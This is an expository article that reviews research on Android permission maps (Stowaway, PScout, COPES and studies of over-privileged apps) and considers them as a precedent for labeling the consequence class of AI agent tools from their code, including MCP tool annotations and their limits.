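# Android permission mapping as a precedent for labeling AI agent tools from their code

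## Permissions, permission maps and agent tools

Android permission mapping is a way to determine which permissions an app needs from its code. A permission is a named right, such as READ_CONTACTS, that an app must hold before the system performs certain operations for it. A permission map is a table that lists, for each function Android offers to apps, the permissions a caller needs. A program can use this table and a list of the functions an app calls to compute which permissions the app should request, then compare them with the ones its developer requested. Researchers have repeatedly built such tables since 2011, when a group at Berkeley presented a tool named Stowaway and found that about a third of the apps they examined requested more permissions than they needed.

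The same kind of inference has come up again with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that do things like send an email or delete a file. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which of those calls a person should approve first. One current proposal is to infer from a tool's code how serious its effects could be. This approach has a shorter history than permission mapping, which offers fifteen years of experience, including a good deal with maps that turned out to be wrong.

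### How an app asks and how Android checks

Every Android app comes with a file named AndroidManifest.xml. To request camera access, a developer adds a "uses-permission" element containing the name android.permission.CAMERA to this file, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation site for app programmers. Whether and when Android grants the request depends on how much harm the permission could do.

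*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011), which introduced Stowaway, reports 134 permissions in Android 2.2 and describes three threat levels. Normal permissions guard functions that could annoy users but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper (SET_WALLPAPER). Dangerous permissions guard functions that can spend the user's money or collect private information, such as sending text messages or reading the contact list. Signature and system permissions guard the most powerful operations, such as deleting other apps' packages. Android in effect reserves these permissions for software that comes with the phone and ignores requests for them from ordinary apps.

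Up to Android 5.1, users granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app, and those who objected to one could only cancel the installation. According to the Android Open Source Project, since Android 6.0 apps have requested these permissions at run time, and users can refuse a request and still keep the app. Android still grants normal permissions at installation without a prompt.

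The new model made an unneeded declaration in the manifest somewhat less risky. If an app written for run-time permissions declares CAMERA and never asks for it, Android never grants it. But the Android Open Source Project's *Android permissions for system developers* explains that the system bundles permissions into groups, and that once a user has granted an app one permission in a group, the app can request another and get it without a new prompt. Developers also still have to declare every permission in the manifest, so comparing what an app declares with what its code needs makes as much sense after Android 6 as before.

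Android checks permissions in a system process separate from the app. Each app runs in its own process under its own low-privilege user ID, and by default can reach only its own files. When an app calls an Android library function that reads or changes anything shared, the library forwards the request to a service in the system process. Felt and colleagues trace this route for the clipboard. The app calls ClipboardManager.getText(), the library passes the call to a private stub, and the stub sends a message to ClipboardService, which does the work. The check has to be in the service because an app can bypass the public library and call the stub directly. The service calls a function such as enforceCallingPermission with the name of a permission. If the app does not hold that permission, the function throws a SecurityException and the operation does not go ahead.

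Android enforces some permissions in other ways. For INTERNET, BLUETOOTH and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, Android adds the app to a Linux group when the user installs it, and the Linux kernel controls whether the app can open the relevant sockets and files. Android stores the user's contacts in a content provider, a data store packaged as its own app. A provider can require different permissions for reading and writing, add requirements for particular paths, or run code that checks each query. Android also restricts some intents, the messages that apps and the system send to one another.

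### Why anyone needs a map

So the rules are in at least three kinds of places, and no single file collects them. Felt and colleagues found "no centralized policy for checking permissions when an API is called". The programmers of each service write the checks into their own code, so the protection depends on whether they put the checks in the right places. The Android Open Source Project does keep a central list in Android's source that defines each permission and its protection level, such as "dangerous" for READ_CONTACTS, but the list doesn't link permissions to the functions that require them.

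Developers in 2011 therefore had little documentation of which calls needed permissions. The public interface of Android 2.2 described 8,648 functions, and the documentation gave permission requirements for 78. To find out whether a given call needed a permission, a developer could guess, ask on a message board, or test it. Researchers had the same problem on a larger scale, since they couldn't tell whether an app requested too many permissions without knowing which ones it needed. The problem remains. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), in *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, survey the research up to 2022 and find only a few maps, which they describe as limited or by now obsolete, although thousands of later studies draw on that work.

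### The inference in two steps

Given a map, the reasoning is short. Write C(a) for the set of system functions that app a calls, and M(c) for the set of permissions that the map lists for function c. The first step is to find C(a) in the app's code. The second is to look up every member and pool the results:

R(a) = ⋃ M(c), for all c in C(a)

R(a) is the required set. With D(a) for the set of permissions the manifest declares, two differences follow:

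over-privilege = D(a) − R(a)

under-declaration = R(a) − D(a)

Take a small app that declares READ_CONTACTS, INTERNET and CAMERA, and suppose that an analyst finds three calls in its code.

| Call in the app | Permissions in the map |
|---|---|
| Query the contacts store | READ_CONTACTS |
| Open a network connection | INTERNET |
| Format a date | none |

The required set is {READ_CONTACTS, INTERNET}. Subtracting it from the declared set leaves {CAMERA}, so the app is over-privileged by one permission. Subtracting the declared set from the required set leaves nothing, so the app has every permission it needs. If the developer had forgotten to declare INTERNET, the second difference would be {INTERNET}, and the app would fail the first time it tried to connect.

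That failure explains why the two differences get such unequal attention. Developers tend to find under-declaration in testing, because something breaks. Over-privilege breaks nothing, so a developer can ship an over-privileged app for years. Felt and colleagues point out that users of such an app see unnecessary warnings and suffer more if it has a security hole. An attacker who takes over the example app gets access to the camera, which the app itself never uses.

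The example also shows how errors in the map lead to wrong results. If the map has no entry for opening a network connection, which is called a missing mapping, R(a) shrinks to {READ_CONTACTS} and INTERNET looks superfluous. A developer who trusts that result and deletes the line breaks the app. This mistake is easy to make because the kernel enforces INTERNET, so a researcher who collected only the permission checks in the framework (the Android system code that implements these functions) would miss it. If the map instead wrongly lists CAMERA for the date function, it contains a false mapping, a requirement that no call to the function triggers, and CAMERA is no longer reported as surplus. Failing to find a call in the app has the same effect as a missing mapping, even when the map is perfect.

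The formula also simplifies by treating M(c) as fixed for each function, whereas Felt and colleagues found functions whose required permissions depend on the arguments. For example, apps query contacts with the same function they use for every other content provider, and the address they pass to it determines which permission they need. A map for such functions has to include the address as well as the function name.

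### Reading code and running it

Both steps require finding out what a program does, and the two basic ways to do this are static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis draws conclusions from a program's code without running it. It can cover branches that a tester would never trigger, but it can also include branches that no real run ever reaches. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does. Everything it records did happen, but it misses calls that the test didn't trigger, such as one behind a button that nobody pressed.

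A call graph shows which functions in a program may call which others. Analysts can use it to trace a chain of calls from an app's start-up code, through a helper, to a library function that needs READ_CONTACTS. A call graph of the framework can similarly connect a function that apps call to a permission check several calls below it.

Reflection, which means calling a function through a name held as data at run time, makes these graphs incomplete. An ordinary call includes the function's name in the code, but a reflective call may include only a variable, which the program fills from a file or from a string it builds as it runs. A static analysis has to work out that string before it can identify the function. Java makes reflection available to every Android app, and some apps use it to reach hidden library functions that Google advises developers not to use. An app cannot use reflection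 to reach into the system process, because the Java code there runs in a separate virtual machine.

### Agent tools and the hints that come with them

Most agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client inside the application that hosts the agent connects to it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes documentation for a codebase using two servers, one with tools for reading and writing files and another with a tool for fetching web pages. The client requests a list of tools from each server and passes the descriptions to the language model. The model replies with a request to call a tool, and the client makes the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model has finished.

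The client receives a tool's name and input schema, usually a description, and perhaps some annotations, but not its code. The code may be available to inspect if the server runs on the user's own machine, but an outside analyst cannot read it if the server runs remotely. Android apps are easier to study in this respect because their compiled code has to be on the phone.

The protocol has no counterpart to Android's permission check either. It defines messages and roles and leaves safety to application developers. Bühler and colleagues observe that many servers run as sub-processes of the agent and inherit all its operating-system privileges, so a server that looks up addresses can often read the user's private keys too. They propose a capability manifest, a file modelled on Android's that declares which resources a server may use.

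A host cannot decide which calls a person should approve just from knowing what a server may touch. It also needs a consequence class, a label for how serious and how reversible a tool's effects can be. The protocol's nearest equivalent is a set of four yes-or-no hints, in place since the March 2025 revision. The definitions below follow *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of the Model Context Protocol's programming reference, and the uses come from a post by the maintainers on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

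| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if absent | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite, beyond merely adding | true | Show a warning first if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
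| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | true | Treat the output with suspicion if true |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. Together, the read-only and destructive hints roughly classify tools as read-only, additive or destructive. The defaults are pessimistic, so a client that follows them treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive. The maintainers report that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

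These hints are still current. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the 28 July revision lists large changes, such as the removal of sessions, but none to the hints. In March the maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one for marking trust and sensitivity, co-written by GitHub and OpenAI staff. The July changelog lists none of the five.

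The hints are weak because the server's author writes them. A malicious author can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. Honest authors can also get hints wrong, as honest Android developers did with their manifests. Borrowing from Android is attractive because a label that somebody else derives from the code would not depend on the author's word.

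### From permissions to consequences

Android already links code to consequences through two lookups. The permission map links a function to a permission, and Google's list of definitions links the permission to a threat level. Researchers had to reconstruct the permission map, while people at Google assigned the threat levels by judgment. These levels resemble consequence classes, but they do not transfer neatly to agents. READ_CONTACTS and WRITE_CONTACTS are both "dangerous", so the level does not separate reading an address book from wiping it, whereas the read-only and destructive hints do.

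The example app above can send the user's whole address book to a stranger because it holds both READ_CONTACTS and INTERNET. INTERNET alone can do little harm, and it is a normal permission, a type that the Android guide from the programming course CodePath describes as unable to do much harm. The problem is worse for agents because users mix tools from several servers in one session. A label on a single tool can't express the risk of combining it with others. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool for searching email, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out.

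Tool authors may also be hiding something, whereas most over-privileged apps in the early studies came from confused developers. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a supposed Google Maps server that first sets its destination to maps.googleapis.com and then replaces it with 35.34.36.78, an address it assembles from lists of character codes. A lookup on the function would correctly identify a network request, but not its destination.

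A researcher who doubts an entry in a permission map can call the function without the permission and see whether Android refuses. There is usually no comparable test for how harmful a tool's action is, and two sensible people may disagree about how bad it was to delete a customer record. The question is therefore whether a lookup from the functions in a tool's code to a consequence class can label tools well enough to decide which calls go to a person for review. The lookup can under-label a tool, giving it a milder class than its real effects warrant, so that a harmful call runs without review. It can also over-label tools, which sends people so many harmless requests that they may stop reading them.

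## 2011: Stowaway builds a permission map by running the API

Felt and colleagues built Stowaway's permission map through dynamic analysis of Android. They ran about 14,000 functions of Android's API (application programming interface, the set of functions that apps can call) and recorded which permissions the system checked. They then used the map in static analysis, judging apps from their compiled code.

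In the same year, Vidas, Christin and Cranor used a simpler method in *Curbing Android Permission Creep*. They compiled a map by hand from the Android 2.2 documentation, for a tool that warned developers about surplus permissions as they wrote code. This was awkward because the documentation phrased requirements in several different ways, and the requirement for restartPackage appeared in the text about another function. For location, the permission depended on a constant that the programmer passed in: GPS_PROVIDER required fine location and NETWORK_PROVIDER required coarse. Vidas and colleagues thought that fuzzing, which means calling functions automatically with many different inputs, might suit some requirements better, and Felt and colleagues did something close to that.

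### Calling the functions

Permission checks are scattered across Android's services, but most call the same validation code. Felt and colleagues modified that code in Android 2.2 to log every check. If a test called a function and a check for READ_CONTACTS then appeared in the log, the function probably needed that permission.

The researchers then had to call as many functions as possible. Java groups functions into classes, and the API had 1,665 classes with 16,732 functions, counting the private and hidden ones that apps can reach only by reflection. Many of these functions need an object as an argument, and often only another function can produce that object, so calling functions one at a time with made-up values fails for many of them.

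For this problem, they used Randoop, which Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues introduced in *Feedback-directed Random Test Generation* (2007) to find bugs in Java and .NET libraries. Randoop picks a function at random and looks for arguments. For a number or a true-or-false value, it draws on a small pool that includes −1, 0, 1 and true. For an object, it reuses the result of a sequence of calls that has already worked. By default, it passes null, Java's empty value, only if no such sequence exists. It then joins the earlier sequences and the new call into one longer sequence. If this duplicates an old sequence, Randoop discards it; otherwise, it runs it immediately.

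If a sequence finishes normally, Randoop can use the objects it produced in later calls, but it doesn't build on a sequence that throws an exception. Pacheco and colleagues give the example that if taking the square root of −1 is an error, there is no sense in generating a longer test that takes the logarithm of the result. This feedback lets Randoop reach functions that need several steps of setup without spending most of its time on sequences that fail at the first step.

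Felt and colleagues adapted Randoop to run as an Android app and log each function it called, so they could match calls to permission checks. It still could not generate many of the inputs it needed. For instance, an app gets a WifiManager object by calling getSystemService with the text "wifi", which a random generator is unlikely to produce, so they added such constants to Randoop's pool of inputs by hand. The API was also too large to test all at once, so they tested related classes together, such as Account and AccountManager.

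Randoop also failed on some Android functions that work only after another specific function has run, even though no object passes between the two. It strings calls together only to produce arguments, so it could not find these orderings. Many functions that rely on native code, which is compiled from languages such as C, crashed if the test called them too early, and the crash ended the whole test run. Randoop covered 60% of the functions.

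Felt and colleagues therefore wrote a test generator whose output a person could edit. It took a list of functions and produced at least one test for each, using a pool of default arguments. If a function had several parameters with several possible values, the generator produced a test for every combination. When a test failed, someone changed the order of the calls, supplied a better argument or added code to set up the right conditions. This method took more work than using Randoop but less than writing all the tests by hand. It raised coverage to 85% overall, and to nearly 100% in classes where at least one function checked a permission.

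### Correcting the log

The log could not be used directly as the map because some of its matches between functions and permission checks were wrong. Asynchronous functions return before their work is finished, so their checks could appear in the log after the next test had begun and be matched to the wrong function. Other functions checked a permission only for certain arguments, or only if the app had made another call first, so a function's check could appear in one run and not in another.

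Felt and colleagues wrote tests to confirm the entry for every function in the map, varying the arguments and the order of calls. They ran each test with and without the permission, and accepted the entry if the test threw a security exception without the permission and succeeded with it.

The researchers also looked for functions that need two permissions and functions that accept either of two. The formula R(a) = ⋃ M(c) handles functions that need both, since both permissions go into the required set. It can't express a choice between permissions, because a union includes all of them, so a map has to record alternatives separately. The main example is location, where every function that accepts ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION also accepts ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, except for TelephonyManager.listen(), an exception that may be a bug. Elsewhere, a stronger-sounding permission doesn't include a weaker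 one, so an app with only WRITE_CONTACTS can't read contacts.

Dawoud and Bugiel (2021) wrote in *Bringing Balance to the Force* that Stowaway detects only the first permission a function checks. This is hard to reconcile with the manual tests for multiple permissions, although it may describe the automated results before anyone corrected them.

The Linux kernel enforces the INTERNET permission, so the modified validation code did not detect checks for it. Felt and colleagues instead searched the documentation and the web for any function that appeared to access the network, including functions in general Java packages such as java.net, and tested each one.

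The researchers collected the addresses, or URIs, of Android's own data stores, called content providers, and tried to query, insert, update and delete at each one without any permissions. Whenever Android refused, they granted the permission named in the exception and tried again, until nothing failed. Of the 62 providers they examined, 18 required no permission for any of these operations, and all 18 had addresses beginning with content://media.

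To test intents, the researchers built two apps that sent each other every system message name they could find in the API. They also triggered real messages by placing calls, sending texts, and connecting and disconnecting Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. They found 23 broadcasts (intents sent to every app that has asked for them) that an app needed a permission to receive.

### What the tests missed

The uncovered 15% comes to about 2,500 functions, roughly a third of them native. Many of the native functions take integers that represent memory addresses, and a wrong number tends to crash the app, so the testers could not supply valid arguments on a large scale.

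Most of the others were in packages (groups of related classes) where Randoop had not triggered any permission checks. Felt and colleagues decided not to write editable tests for those packages. This saved a lot of work, but it assumed that the packages contained no checks. In some of them, Randoop may have missed checks only because it couldn't construct the objects it needed.

The 85% coverage is also less thorough than it sounds. Felt and colleagues counted a function as covered if it ran without throwing an exception, and they did not measure how many of its internal branches had run. The map could therefore miss a permission check in an untested branch of a covered function.

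Bartel, Klein and colleagues found such cases in *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (2014). They compared Stowaway's map with one they had derived from Android 2.2's code, leaving out permissions that Android checks in native code or the kernel. The two maps agreed for 552 of 671 functions. For the other 119, their map listed at least one more permission than Stowaway's.

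Some of those extra permissions came from code that was irrelevant to real calls, so not all 119 are errors in Stowaway. But Bartel and colleagues give two clear examples of checks that Stowaway missed. CallerInfo.getCallerId() needs READ_PHONE_STATE only if the phone number passed to it is the voicemail number. MountService.shutdown() checks MOUNT_UNMOUNT_FILESYSTEMS only if the storage device is present but not mounted and is shared over USB. A tester who doesn't already know about these conditions has little reason to try them.

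The method was also laborious to repeat. The map describes Android 2.2, and mapping another version would have required making a new modified build and editing tests by hand again. Solanki and colleagues report that Stowaway's code and map are no longer available and that nobody can extend the tool to recent versions. According to Dawoud and Bugiel, Stowaway's low coverage and the manual effort it required motivated PScout, a 2012 tool that derived a much larger map by analyzing Android's code.

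### The map and the documentation

The tests found 1,259 functions with permission checks, while the documentation gave requirements for only 78. This gap somewhat overstates the difficulty for ordinary developers, because the 1,259 include 428 private stubs, which developers were not supposed to call directly, and 15 functions that a phone manufacturer had added. The remaining 816 functions are in the ordinary API classes. That is still more than ten times the documented number, though about 12% of them need permissions that Android in effect reserves for pre-installed software.

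For six of the 78 documented functions, the documentation disagreed with the tests.

| Documentation | Test result |
|---|---|
| Requires MANAGE_ACCOUNTS, a dangerous permission | GET_ACCOUNTS, a normal permission, is enough |
| Requires ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES | No such permission exists |
| Requires BLUETOOTH | Requires BLUETOOTH_ADMIN |
| Requires one permission | Requires two |
| Requires one permission (two functions) | Either of two permissions is enough |

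Felt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the documentation or Android's code was wrong. If the documentation described what Google intended, some of these discrepancies might be security holes in Android. The errors also reached developers. Five of the 900 apps in their larger survey requested ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES, the permission that doesn't exist.

The tests also showed that 15 of Android's 134 permissions protected nothing in the standard API. One was BRICK, often cited as an especially frightening permission, which appeared only in code that could never run. Another was used by functions that HTC and Samsung had added to some phones for 4G networks, so a map of Google's Android could be wrong for a phone that another company had modified.

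Google has since documented more of the requirements. Programmers can now tag a function in Android's source with @RequiresPermission to state that it needs a certain permission, all of several permissions or any one of them. But when Dawoud and Bugiel tested 439 functions in Android 10, they found that the documentation gave incomplete permission information for 66 and wrong information for nine. In *Measuring and Characterizing (Mis)compliance of the Android Permission System*, Barzolevskaia, Branca and Stakhanova (2024) counted 1,388 contradictions, most of them minor, between the documentation and the source code of Android 10 to 13. In one case, Google's published lists classed OVERRIDE_WIFI_CONFIG as open to all developers, while a comment in the source code warned that third-party apps should not use it.

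### Reading an app

Stowaway then used the map to analyze apps. It first ran an app's compiled code through Dedexer, a disassembler that turns the code into a readable list of instructions, and picked out every call to a standard API function. An app's own classes can inherit functions from Android's, so a call that appears to go to the app's code may really go to Android's. To catch these calls, Stowaway tracked which functions each class had inherited. It also tried to resolve reflective calls and partly succeeded.

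The permission an app needs to use a content provider depends on the address, so Stowaway collected every string in the app that began with "content://". It also collected known constants that stand for such addresses, such as BOOKMARKS_URI for content://browser/bookmarks. It then looked up which permissions each address required.

Stowaway couldn't determine which operation an app performed at an address, because an app can read or change a provider's data in many ways and the analysis didn't follow them. Felt and colleagues therefore assumed that the app might need any permission associated with any operation there. Suppose an app declares both READ_CONTACTS and WRITE_CONTACTS but only reads contacts. Stowaway finds the address of the contacts store, counts both permissions as required, and misses that the app is over-privileged. But the assumption also means that failing to identify the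 operation never causes a false warning for an app that does change contacts.

For intents, Stowaway used ComDroid, an existing analysis tool, to follow each message from where the app created it to where the app sent it. Stowaway then checked whether sending or receiving that message required a permission. When ComDroid couldn't identify a message, Stowaway searched all the text in the app for the names of protected intents.

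Stowaway used separate rules for INTERNET and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE. An app that displays a web page inside its own screen uses a component called WebView, which always requires INTERNET. Developers can create a WebView in code or declare it in a layout file, so Stowaway checked both. SD card access was harder to detect because almost any file operation might use the card. Stowaway assumed that an app needed WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE if "sdcard" appeared anywhere in its text or layout files, or if it called a function that returned the card's location. An app would meet this condition even if "sdcard" appeared only in an error message.

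Stowaway also did not try to remove dead code, which is code that can never run. If a developer included a function that sends text messages but never used it, Stowaway still counted the permission as needed. Like the rules for content providers and the SD card, this raised the estimate. Felt and colleagues describe the result as the maximum set of permissions an app may require. They were looking for unneeded permissions, so a high estimate of need made each warning more credible, but it also meant that Stowaway missed some over-privilege, and they did not measure how much.

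### Checking 40 apps by hand

To find out how often Stowaway's warnings were right, Felt and colleagues picked 40 apps at random from their collection of 940. Stowaway flagged 18 of them and reported 42 unnecessary permissions. The researchers then searched the code of those 18 apps for operations Stowaway had missed, gaps in the map, and messages to other apps that might require the sender to have a permission. Whenever they found code that could plausibly need a permission, they wrote a new test for the map. They also ran ten of the 18 apps on their modified Android, and the results matched their reading of the code. Some of the others no longer worked because the servers they depended on had moved or changed.

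Three of the 42 warnings were false, or 7%. One flagged app was not over-privileged, which left 17 apps with 39 unnecessary permissions. Because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval for the share of false warnings would run from under 2% to nearly 20%, assuming the warnings were independent. The check covered only the apps that Stowaway had flagged, so it did not test whether the other 22 had unnecessary permissions.

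All three false warnings came from gaps in the map. In two cases, the app used Runtime.exec, a Java function that runs shell commands such as logcat, which prints the phone's system logs and requires the READ_LOGS permission. In the third, the app displayed a web page that asked for the user's position through HTML5, which required a location permission.

As with the missing INTERNET entry described earlier, an error in the map looks like a developer's mistake. Stowaway correctly finds the call to Runtime.exec, but the map lists no permission for that function. Stowaway therefore leaves READ_LOGS out of the required set, and an app that needs it for logcat appears over-privileged. Stowaway's generous reading of apps doesn't prevent this, because it can only add calls to the list, and a call with no permission in the map adds nothing to the required set.

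Felt and colleagues wrote tests for these cases and updated the map, but neither case fits well in a table that matches functions to permissions. The permissions Runtime.exec requires depend on the command, which an app can assemble as it runs. The need for a location permission came from the web page, which the website's owner can change after an analyst has finished analyzing the app.

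## 2011 to 2013: How many apps requested unneeded permissions, and why

After checking Stowaway's warnings by hand on 40 apps, Felt and colleagues ran the tool on the other 900 in their collection. It flagged 323 of them, or 35.8%, for requesting at least one permission they didn't seem to need. Over the next two years, other groups reported rates between 18% and 45%.

Felt and colleagues had downloaded their apps in October 2010, about nine in ten of them from lists of the most popular free and paid apps. In 105 of the 900, Stowaway could not work out every reflective call, which can cause false warnings. It flagged 53% of those apps, compared with 32.7% of the other 795. Felt and colleagues suspected that the gap came partly from false warnings and partly from developers making more mistakes in complicated apps. (Their breakdown by reflection adds up to 316 flagged apps, not 323, and they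 don't account for the other seven.)

For the 795 apps, they assumed that 7% of the warnings were false, as in the hand-checked sample, which lowered the over-privilege rate to 30.4%. However, that 7% is a share of warnings rather than apps. Only one of the 18 flagged apps in the sample was not over-privileged, and correcting by that rate would give 30.9%.

### Why the counts differ

The lowest count came from COPES, a tool that derives its permission map from Android's code. In *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface* (2012), Bartel, Klein and colleagues started with 2,057 popular or new apps from the official market and discarded 1,378 that used reflection or loaded extra code while running. Of the remaining 679 apps, 124 (18%) requested at least one unneeded permission.

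Leaving out apps with reflection explains little of the gap, since Stowaway flagged 31% of the apps that used no reflection. COPES's permission map probably explains more. It covered only 71 permissions, and in 2014 Bartel and colleagues listed CAMERA and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE among those their analysis couldn't check. Both are among the ten permissions that Stowaway most often reported as unneeded. COPES's map also listed more permissions than Stowaway's for some functions, which can make an unneeded request look justified.

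*PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) found at least one extra permission in 543 of 1,260 apps from Google's market, or 43%. Repeating the count with Stowaway's map on the same list of calls gave 564 apps, or 45%. Swapping the maps changed the total by only 21 apps, so the choice between them can't explain why both figures are above 35.8%. *PScout* also used different apps and a different way of finding calls, which combined reading the code with an automatic tester that operated the running apps.

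Au and colleagues warned against treating their counts as absolute measures of over-privilege, because their analysis could miss functions that apps call through reflection. They offered the counts only to compare the two maps. They also tested the over-privileged apps with PScout's shorter permission lists, and the testing tool never triggered a permission error. But the tool ran on a version of Android without phone calls, text messages or GPS, so it could not have exposed every mistake.

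For *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps* (2013), Stevens, Ganz and colleagues ran Stowaway on 10,300 free apps, about a third of them from markets other than Google's. Stowaway flagged 4,565 of the apps (44%) as requesting unneeded permissions. Some were flagged only because Stowaway treats any permission missing from its map as unneeded, including misspelled and invented ones. Counting only permissions in the map lowers the total to 4,055 (39%). The sample also excluded apps that requested no permissions, which raises the rate because such apps can't be over-privileged.

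Stevens and colleagues suggested that the rest of the difference might come from an outdated map, lower-quality apps in the other markets, or a real increase. They didn't expect the map's age to matter much, because 94% of the apps could still run on Android 2.2, the version it describes. This is fairly weak evidence, since an app that supports old phones can still call newer functions on new ones.

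| Study | Apps | Map | Apps with an unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 900, mostly popular | Stowaway | 323 (36%) |
| Felt and colleagues | 795 of these, with all reflection handled | Stowaway | 32.7%, or about 30% after correction |
| Bartel and colleagues | 679 without reflection or class loading | COPES | 124 (18%) |
| Au and colleagues | 1,260 | PScout | 543 (43%) |
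| Au and colleagues | The same 1,260 | Stowaway | 564 (45%) |
| Stevens and colleagues | 10,300 free apps with at least one permission | Stowaway | 4,565 (44%), or 4,055 (39%) for permissions in the map |

The best-supported estimate is that about 30% of popular apps in late 2010 requested unneeded permissions, although the correction depends on only 18 flagged apps. The table can't show whether over-privilege became more common, because the samples and methods also changed from year to year.

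In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues looked for a trend by running Stowaway on 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, covering at least three years for each app. About 20% of the apps became over-privileged as they added permissions, 25% were over-privileged from the start and stayed that way, and 12% stopped being over-privileged.

This trend is probably smaller than it looks, because Stowaway's map is old. NFC, which controls short-range radio, is among the five permissions that newly over-privileged apps added most often. It first appeared in Android 2.3, too late for the map, so Stowaway would report it as unneeded even in an app that used it.

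### Usually one permission too many

Most over-privileged apps requested only a few unneeded permissions. Among the 795 apps with fully handled reflection, 56% of the over-privileged ones had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. The other studies' results are much closer to these than they are on how many apps were over-privileged. Bartel and colleagues found one extra permission in 64.5% of over-privileged apps and two in another 23.4%. Au and colleagues found one extra permission in 53% of over-privileged apps with PScout's map and 54% with Stowaway's.

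Stowaway most often reported ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE as unneeded, in 16% of the over-privileged apps. This permission lets an app check the phone's network connection. READ_PHONE_STATE, a dangerous permission that gives access to identifiers such as the phone's serial number, came next at 13%. CAMERA and CALL_PHONE were each unneeded in 6%.

### Where the extra requests came from

Felt and colleagues explained many of the extra requests by looking at what the apps did instead. One common mistake was to request a permission for work that another app does. For example, an app needs the CAMERA permission to operate the camera itself. If it sends an intent to open the phone's own camera app instead, only the camera app needs the permission. Felt and colleagues call an app that does work for another app in this way a "deputy".

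Of the apps that requested CAMERA needlessly, 81% sent an intent to open the camera app. Similarly, 82% of the apps that requested INTERNET needlessly opened a web address in the browser, and 44% of those that requested CALL_PHONE needlessly opened the phone's dialer. One app requested INSTALL_PACKAGES although it used the Android Market to install another app.

These percentages describe very few apps. Since 6% of roughly 260 over-privileged apps requested CAMERA needlessly, the 81% is about 13 of 16 apps. Felt and colleagues also don't report how often other apps send the same intents. Many apps open web pages in the browser, so the 82% doesn't establish that this confusion caused the INTERNET requests.

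The camera figure is more convincing because fewer apps have a reason to open the camera. In their much larger sample, Stevens and colleagues found that 260 of 1,244 requests for CAMERA were unneeded (21%), compared with 193 of 9,789 for INTERNET (2%). This difference fits the deputy explanation but doesn't test it directly.

A permission map handles deputies correctly, since the app that sends the intent doesn't need the permission. The same lookup would be misleading for an agent tool's consequence class, because a tool that uses another program to delete a file has the same effect as one that deletes the file itself, even if its own code never calls a delete function.

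Similar names caused other mistakes. ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE and ACCESS_WIFI_STATE sound alike but apply to different classes, and developers often requested both when they needed only one. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily, 71% needed the network permission. Of those that requested the network permission unnecessarily, 32% needed the Wi-Fi permission. One app requested MOUNT_UNMOUNT_FILESYSTEMS to receive a message called MEDIA_MOUNTED, which doesn't require that permission.

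Developers also confused functions within a class. Android's Settings.Secure class contains functions that read settings, which need no permission, and functions that change them, which need WRITE_SETTINGS. Two of the hand-checked apps only read settings but requested WRITE_SETTINGS. The documentation sometimes gave a permission for a whole class without saying which functions needed it, so Felt and colleagues recommended listing permissions for each function.

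Stevens and colleagues tested a broader version of this explanation. They counted how many other permissions shared classes with each permission, expecting unsure developers to request several of them together. The count had no significant effect on needless requests across 94 permissions. The explanation can still fit individual cases. More than 99% of the 429 requests for ACCESS_LOCATION_EXTRA_COMMANDS were unneeded, compared with only 3% of requests for the ordinary location permissions. Developers may have added it alongside the ordinary ones.

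Some developers copied bad advice. One app in the hand-checked sample requested ACCESS_WIFI_STATE to receive a message about Wi-Fi changes. In May 2011, the third result in a Google search for that message wrongly said it required the permission. This is only one case, however. Stevens and colleagues checked a number of examples on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that the code almost always came with the minimal set of permissions.

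Stevens and colleagues also found that developers made proportionally fewer mistakes with popular permissions. Their fitted relationship implies that a permission with twice as many requests has only about 50% more unneeded ones. They suggest that developers find better answers about popular permissions online. A simpler possible explanation is that more apps need the popular permissions. If nearly every app uses the internet, a request for INTERNET will seldom be unneeded, whatever its developer knows about permissions.

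Other unneeded requests were left over from older versions of Android or from testing. Among the over-privileged apps, 8% requested ACCESS_GPS or ACCESS_LOCATION, which Android had deprecated in 2008. All but one of these apps required a newer version of Android than the last one with those permissions, so support for old phones does not explain the requests. Another 5% needlessly requested ACCESS_MOCK_LOCATION, which developers use to feed an app false positions during testing. All of these also requested a real location permission, so their developers had probably forgotten to remove the test permission before release.

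Finally, 9% of over-privileged apps requested permissions that Android reserves for the manufacturer's software. Their developers had either requested these permissions by mistake or removed the code that used them after finding that it didn't work, but left the request in.

### A reason to ask early

Felt and colleagues also describe why developers might knowingly request permissions their apps don't yet need. At the time, Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested additional permissions. A developer planning to add a photo feature could avoid this by requesting CAMERA a year early, and the app would look over-privileged until the feature arrived.

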